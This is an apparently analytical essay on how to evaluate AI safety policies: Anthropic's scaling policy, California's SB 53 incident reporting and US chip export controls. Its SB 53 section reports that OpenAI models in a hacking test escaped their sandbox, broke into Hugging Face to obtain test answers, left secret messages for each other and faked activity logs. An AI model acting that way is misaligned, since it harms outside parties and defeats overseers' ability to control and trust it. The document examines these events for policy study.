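Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something very like the policy, mainly because the work required coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same checks. These people worked in different departments and disagreed about the danger,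 but a public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. Later, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

Details like these would be unlikely if the policy had been a formality. But they come from a man who had promoted such policies since 2023, and there are other explanations for the safeguards. Anthropic may have built them simply because it feared an attack. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that reason in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of its models and had blocked possible attempts to misuse them. Anthropic may also have been responding to the same pressures as its competitors, several of which added safeguards against biological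 misuse in 2025. Comparing Anthropic with them would not show which explanation is right, because the competitors may have been copying Anthropic.

Planning documents from 2024 would be better evidence. If they show that managers assigned people to the classifiers because a launch depended on them, the policy was probably the cause. Based on the public evidence, the policy probably made the safeguards stronger and brought them forward, but Anthropic might well have built weaker ones anyway. Karnofsky is unsure whether the safeguards were worth the effort.

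A safeguard may also stop working after it is built. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic later disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a chemical and biological classifier. The ASL-3 safeguards began in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap disclosed by August 2026 was almost certainly open in February 2026, when Anthropic listed its classifiers among the policy's successes.

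Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It pushed Anthropic to build up its security work, which he thinks was good, but it also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. He now doubts that weights were the best focus, and worries that duller, more general security work suffered. Some employees thought ASL-3 security had to stop a skilled insider with authorised access to the weights, while others were aiming lower. An evaluator who recorded only whether Anthropic had met the standard would have missed both the policy's mixed effects and the disagreement about what the standard required.

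### Imitation by companies and legislators

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its announcement. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have now followed Anthropic. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have since called on frontier developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks.

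The order of events fits the theory, but others were also promoting the idea. Karnofsky had developed it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and they were pitching it to developers. Any resemblance between OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's may exist because both drew on METR's proposal. Governments were also pressing for frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them.

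Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a 90% chance of adopting frameworks by mid-2024 if Anthropic's example influenced them, and a 60% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so their adoption of frameworks would raise the probability that Anthropic influenced them from 50% to only 60%. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Interviews with the people who drafted those frameworks could test that claim.

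Lobbying is the main alternative explanation for the laws. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It could have done this without a policy of its own, though having one may still have helped. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers find it much easier to require what developers already do, because policymakers care a great deal about not slowing the industry down. The laws are consistent with this. They require frameworks, which many developers already had, but none requires a developer to pause or to adopt the most ambitious safeguards, which nobody had put into practice. The laws would also look like this if companies had blocked anything more expensive.

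### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that it could show to other companies and governments. Instead, its models came close to thresholds and nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed them. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and gives biological risk as an example. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. The results aren't strong evidence of high risk either, since a model with extensive knowledge of biology may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

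In process tracing, these quick tests would be called hoop tests. A model that could help someone build a weapon would almost certainly pass, so a model that failed was probably safe. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models pass, and that 10% of harmless models passed a few years ago but 90% do now, because models know more biology. A pass would then have multiplied the odds that a model was dangerous by about 10 a few years ago, but would multiply them by only 1.1 now. Failing would still be evidence that a model is safe, but hardly any new models fail.

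To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which Karnofsky describes as randomised and well resourced. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Still, if a trial showed that an older model clearly helped novices, a newer one probably would too, so the trial would justify safeguards on both. If the older model did not help, an evaluator would learn little about the newer one, so slow trials can rarely justify removing safeguards.

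In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Adding safeguards to its own products under this uncertainty was reasonable, but "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for asking a competitor or a legislature to bear large costs. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that developers would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade others.

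The mechanism had some effect, as Anthropic acknowledges, and Karnofsky credits it with slightly more. He argues that as models did better on the tests, developers admitted to greater risks and invested more in safeguards, when they could simply have designed harder tests.

### Governments and the higher levels

Anthropic's hope for government action depended heavily on agreement about risk. It had expected that no single company could achieve some later safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. It cites a report in which the think tank RAND judged this level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. By February 2026, in Anthropic's view, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress in the US federal government.

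Judging a failure requires a counterfactual, just as judging a success does. If the policy had doubled the chance of federal action from 5% to 10% (illustrative figures), there would still have been a 90% chance of no action. The slow response is therefore weak evidence that the policy had no influence on government. It is much stronger evidence against the theory's assumption that governments would become concerned on their own as models became more capable. Anthropic has dropped that assumption and now describes government engagement as a long-term project.

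The distant levels also caused harm inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the matching safeguards in that time without a pause or something close to it. ASL-4 seemed abstract and daunting, and preparing for it lacked the urgency of building the classifiers, which had been an ambitious but achievable goal.

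He also describes enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold, or that safeguards were on track, because any other answer could be very damaging to the company. He does not think anyone made an unreasonable decision. But an outsider can learn less from each finding of "below the threshold", because the company had a strong reason to reach it whether or not it was true.

### The pause commitment

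The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could not keep up with the required safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the policy always had an exception, which at first covered only extreme emergencies. The second version of the policy widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching a threshold without equivalent protections, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

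Version 3.0 removes the language that implied a pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

The company's main reason is that risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that if crossing a threshold can trigger a pause, a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed one.

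Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic was right to admit the change early but accuses it of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had once rebuked a critic and insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should be held to account. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop, but said the new commitments still have some force because outsiders will be able to verify more.

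The two sides also disagree about what the theory of change was. None of the four mechanisms in Anthropic's review requires a pause, and Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. According to Mowshowitz, many people had accepted the policy as a compromise because they believed it would force a pause if safeguards fell behind. If that was the theory, Anthropic removed its essential part, the pause requirement, before it had been tested. An evaluator would want the theory written down before the results came in, but Anthropic's review presents the mechanisms together with its judgments of how they worked.

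Mayne's method calls for revising a theory when a link fails, but a failed link does not by itself justify loosening the promise. Ambiguous test results alone are a reason for caution. Anthropic could have kept adding safeguards whenever it could not rule out a danger, as it did in May 2025. At higher levels this would have been far more expensive, and no competitor had agreed to share the cost. The case for loosening the promise therefore depends on whether a pause by Anthropic would have persuaded others to slow down or only let them overtake it. The evidence on the four mechanisms does not show which would have happened, because no frontier developer has tried such a pause.

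Williams and Freund were at first rather negative. They expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They became more positive partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company would not follow. They also note that Anthropic kept all its safeguards. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

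They add that a company that believes the problem is collective should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's record since then is mixed. Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. But Mowshowitz doubts that a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic would have been better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Grading its own theory

Williams and Freund warn that, under version 3.0, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's review of its old policy has the same weakness. The review is more credible for admitting two failures than if it had found only successes, but both failures support the policy change that Anthropic announced the same day. Anthropic also credits the successes to its policy and blames the failures mostly on the immature science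 of testing models and the political climate, which are outside causes.

Outsiders cannot take over the job, because only insiders know why a team got more staff or a launch slipped, but they can look for faults in the insiders' account. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

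In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the policy is not the main reason the risk is low, and the risk could rise as models improve even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard.

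Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion whether the risk was high or low, the conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

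Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its feedback led to only minor changes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of those employees. It also helped to invent the type of policy under which Anthropic writes these reports. These ties are a reason to doubt METR more when it agrees that the risk is low than when it criticises Anthropic's evidence, because a friendly reviewer would have little reason to invent faults.

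### A threshold met on expectation

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic faced the same kind of ambiguity at another threshold. Version 3.0 had set this one at AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold and stated publicly that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above 2 plausible.

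METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Karnofsky had expected candour to be easier once a pause no longer depended on the answer. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

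METR then assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing in October 2026. Most of its team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A composite of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up.

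METR published both documents on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its sale of shares to the public that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

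Acting on an expectation instead of waiting for conclusive tests leaves more time to prepare. The announcement also fits Karnofsky's view that a company will declare a threshold more readily when no pause follows. But METR's findings, published five days earlier, could also explain the timing, as could the legal reasons a company selling shares has to disclose its risks. Outsiders could test Anthropic's expectation if the company published how much acceleration it expects and by what date.

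## A law meant to produce evidence: the first year of California's SB 53

Anthropic chose what to tell the public about its progress, but California now requires some disclosure of this kind by law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The disclosures are meant to help legislators write better rules later.

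SB 53 is easier to evaluate early than most AI safety policies because its main product is information. After a year, an evaluator can ask whether the state knows more than it would have without the law. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and the state office that collects incident reports concluded that OpenAI was not required to file one.

### Trust but verify

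*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the law's theory of change. AI companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to inform later policy. This is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by letting the state start collecting information before it knows which rules would work. People close to the policy wrote the guide. One has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

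SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can sue them for up to $1 million per violation.

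All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

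These reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information from the reports. Confidentiality should make developers more willing to report, but it limits what people outside government can learn. Only a few companies train models this large, so a summary detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which company it describes.

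### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Without being told to, the models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

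Outside lawyers had already reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the incident with the law's four categories and found that OpenAI "arguably" had no duty to report.

| Critical safety incident | What happened |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
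| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Far less damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but no one is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

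Only the fourth category can apply without harm, and all its conditions must be met. One condition is that the incident did not occur in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exception too broadly, as if running a safety test were enough to exclude the incident.

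They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate. Mission Local reports that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much more likely, but they came out more than two weeks after Snow told the hearing that no report was due.

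The remaining condition is the hardest to apply. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's models did both, but on a small scale. Arnold and Llerena doubted that a break-in that did limited damage shows a materially higher risk of one that costs a billion dollars, since most improvements in a model's abilities would raise the risk in the same sense. One could equally argue that an unintended escape shows weak controls as well as strong abilities. The state's answer is defensible, but it depends on a judgement the developer has to make first, often before anyone has investigated.

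### Recording the harm and missing the warning

The first three categories cover only harm that has already happened. If an AI model contributed to 50 deaths, the state would very likely find out without a confidential report. But if thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it unless someone was hurt. The law's whistleblower section uses a slightly wider definition, which also includes weight theft that leads to property damage.

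Legislators had wanted earlier warnings. The law's opening findings state that reporting should let the government respond if models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". At a committee hearing, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, gave "a loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident, according to a CalMatters transcript. The final version added the requirement of death or injury.

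OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises a technical report OpenAI published in August. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. If SB 53 had required reports of such escapes, the first would have been due around mid-June, weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

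Other industries with rare disasters collect this kind of evidence. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA. Nuclear plant operators must report many failures of safety equipment even when the plant releases no radiation, and the regulator estimates how close the more serious failures came to damaging the reactor core. These estimates rely on detailed models of how one failure leads to another. No one has a comparable model for AI, so researchers cannot yet use a count of escapes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

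The count of escapes would still be more informative than a count of injuries. Suppose a careful industry averages two escapes a year and a careless one averages ten, that escapes happen independently, and that one in a thousand injures someone. The chance of a year without injuries is 99.8% in the careful industry and 99.0% in the careless one, a likelihood ratio of 1.01. The chance of a year with no more than two escapes is about 68% in the careful industry and 0.3% in the careless one, a ratio of more than 200.

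That calculation assumes that developers notice and report every escape. If the careless industry noticed only one in ten, it would report about one a year and look safer than the careful industry, which reported both of its escapes. A rise in reports could also mean that monitoring had improved. Evaluators would therefore need to know who noticed each incident first and how long the developer took to act. Hugging Face caught the intruders before OpenAI connected them to its own test, and about a month passed between the first warning and the alert on 27 June. Both facts suggest weak monitoring, however many escapes there were.

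A lower threshold would also require developers to report many harmless events, and an office with few AI specialists might overlook the serious ones. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting should take little effort. They would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risk, and allow periodic reports for events that need no urgent response.

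Even an early report might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI already had the information in May and June and did not act on it. A report would have helped only if writing it had made managers take the problem more seriously, or if state officials had understood it and pressed the company to stop. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without most of the benefit.

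### Checking companies against their own frameworks

Besides its incident rule, SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of violating this requirement.

The first accusation came in February 2026, when the group alleged that OpenAI had released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. The dispute was partly about whether the rules were clear, and the group argued that if they were not, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of a company, which picks its own safety plan, may change it, and must be honest about it. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm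 or deny that it was investigating.

In September the group alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither allegation is a legal finding, and only the Attorney General can bring a case for these penalties.

The allegations show how the law has made some missing disclosures easier to interpret. When researchers scored companies on the White House commitments, they often could not tell whether missing evidence meant a broken promise. If a developer commits in its framework to assessing each new model, and the law requires it to publish a summary of the assessment, a missing summary is much stronger evidence of a violation. But an outsider who sees no incident reports still cannot tell whether there were no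 incidents, the incidents fell below the threshold, or a developer broke the law. Null compliance with New York City's hiring law presents the same problem. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Making a framework binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED. The law may have contributed, but competition would also explain the change, and Anthropic gave that as its main reason.

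### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena found that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so if the break-in fell outside one law's definition, it fell outside the others too. By July 2026 all three states had adopted this definition, although California's first summary of incidents was not due until 2027 and nobody had evaluated how the reporting worked.

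Uniform definitions make it cheaper for companies to comply, but they also prevent a useful comparison. Developers sell the same models in both states, so if New York had required reports of escapes that hurt no one, its officials could have counted the incidents California's rule missed.

Congress could also end the state experiment before it produces much data. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on model development for three years, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The draft includes its own incident reports and independent audits twice a year. A federal rule with the same definition would have the same gap, and states could not try a different definition during those three years.

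### A failed test or a useful failure?

Critics can point out that SB 53 failed the first time it mattered. The law was written with loss of control in mind, but it gave the state no right to a report when models escaped and attacked another company. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

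Wiener thinks an earlier bill of his, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he said this. But he is right to raise the comparison. An evaluator should compare SB 53 with the stronger bill that California came close to adopting, as well as with no law. Outside auditors might have seen the warnings in May, although yearly audits could easily have missed a problem that grew over a few weeks.

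Defenders can reply that a first law was always going to have gaps, and that this one was found and acted on quickly. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Less than a month after OpenAI's announcement, legislators were discussing the reporting threshold in public. Several changes followed:

- On 22 August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported.
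- On 9 September, Newsom signed two laws on outside audits. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.
- On 18 September, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch".
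- On 27 October, the Assembly held an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53. Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.
- On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

The idea for SB 813 predates the incident. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* traces the bill to a recommendation from the governor's expert group, which reported in June 2025, more than a year before the break-in. The incident may still have helped to get the bill signed. There is much stronger evidence that it led to the September order. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents working to defeat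 companies' security protocols, and to people apparently trying to use AI to make biological weapons.

OpenAI's request also looks like a response to the break-in, because the company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is weaker evidence that OpenAI had come to favour strict regulation, because it may have had other motives. The company had been widely criticised, the Attorney General announced an investigation into the hack, and a new rule would also bind its competitors.

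SB 53's theory of change is that information disclosed under the law leads to better rules. The new policies followed a failure, but SB 53 deserves credit for them only if such information contributed. That claim must pass a hoop test: at least some of what legislators learned about the incident should have come from the law's reporting system. The claim appears to fail. Hugging Face published first, OpenAI followed, and METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed to cover only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1, acknowledges that much of what is known about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

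The law may have helped in a smaller way. Because the definition was already law, legislators could apply it to a real event and see which words excluded it. Without SB 53, they might have spent the autumn arguing about whether to require incident reports at all. But this benefit would have come from having a flawed rule to examine, not from any evidence collected under it. California might also have acted without SB 53, since an AI system attacking a company would have alarmed legislators anyway.

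On the evidence so far, the incident rule failed its first test, but that failure has led to proposals that could fix the problem. The framework rules have been somewhat useful. It is too early to say that policy has improved much, because the new audit system is voluntary and the definition of a critical safety incident has not changed.

SB 53's process for updating the law might not have caught the fault. The Department of Technology must review the law every year, but the only definitions the text lists for it to reconsider are "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". All three concern whom the law covers. "Critical safety incident" is not on the list, so the department could meet the law's requirements without ever examining the part that failed.

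### The proposed repair

AB 1 would make incidents like those of the summer reportable. Developers would have to report them within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package introduced the same day, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

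Evaluators inside a company could answer the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask. The 24-hour deadline is harder to assess, because it suits an attack in progress, but a developer may not know within a day what its models did, let alone whether they deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report after the developer has dealt with the problem, which would give the state an early warning and evidence it could use.

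Legislators can partly test the new definition before they vote on it. They could apply it to what OpenAI knew in late May, on 27 June and in mid-July, and work out when the first report would have been due. If that date falls after the break-in, the definition still needs work. They should also try it on ordinary test failures from several developers, to see how many harmless events the office would have to read about for each serious one.

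## The same evidence read two ways: US controls on AI chip exports

The gap in California's incident rule came to light within eight months of the rule taking effect. By contrast, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China since October 2022, and well-informed people still disagree about whether the restrictions work, even though they mostly accept the same facts. In December 2026, for example, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on chips from Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. Supporters of the controls can argue that DeepSeek settled for Huawei because it could not get enough of the better American chips, while critics can argue that China is learning to do without American chips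 because the controls gave it a reason to.

### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department first restricted chips above certain technical limits. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, then sold China slower versions that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those too. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips depend on. A January 2025 rule would have extended licensing requirements to much of the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the department decided in May 2025 not to enforce the new requirements, but that exporters still need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China.

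US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the more powerful H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

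The bureau, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But these approvals were a poor measure of deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes an official who told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal". ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under China's own import licences only in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

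On 16 November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which chips are likely to be diverted.

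### Three aims

When the Commerce Department introduced the controls, it emphasised keeping advanced chips from China's military. Tang describes the aim more broadly, as staying ahead of China in AI. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker competitors, argues that democracies must lead in developing it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives a third aim, which is to extend the American lead so that there is more time to manage the risks of AI and the US has a stronger position in international negotiations.

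How much a piece of evidence matters depends on the aim of the controls. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These purchases are a failure if the aim is to deny chips to the military, because a few dozen chips are enough to train or run a small specialised model, but 56 chips are irrelevant if the aim is to keep a lead.

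Chinese military researchers can also get around the controls by training defence systems on the outputs of US AI models, which needs few chips. Limits on chip sales cannot directly prevent this. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that researchers had done this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

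If export controls gave the United States a one-year lead, a government that only wants to stay ahead would consider them a success. Someone who wants the controls to provide more time to avert a catastrophe would also care how the year was used, and would see little benefit if American companies spent it racing each other.

The aims of keeping a lead and buying time still depend on the same causal chain. The controls should leave China with fewer advanced chips and so less computing power. This should make Chinese models weaker or delay them, which should make the world safer.

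### Fewer chips

Smugglers have undone part of the first step. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

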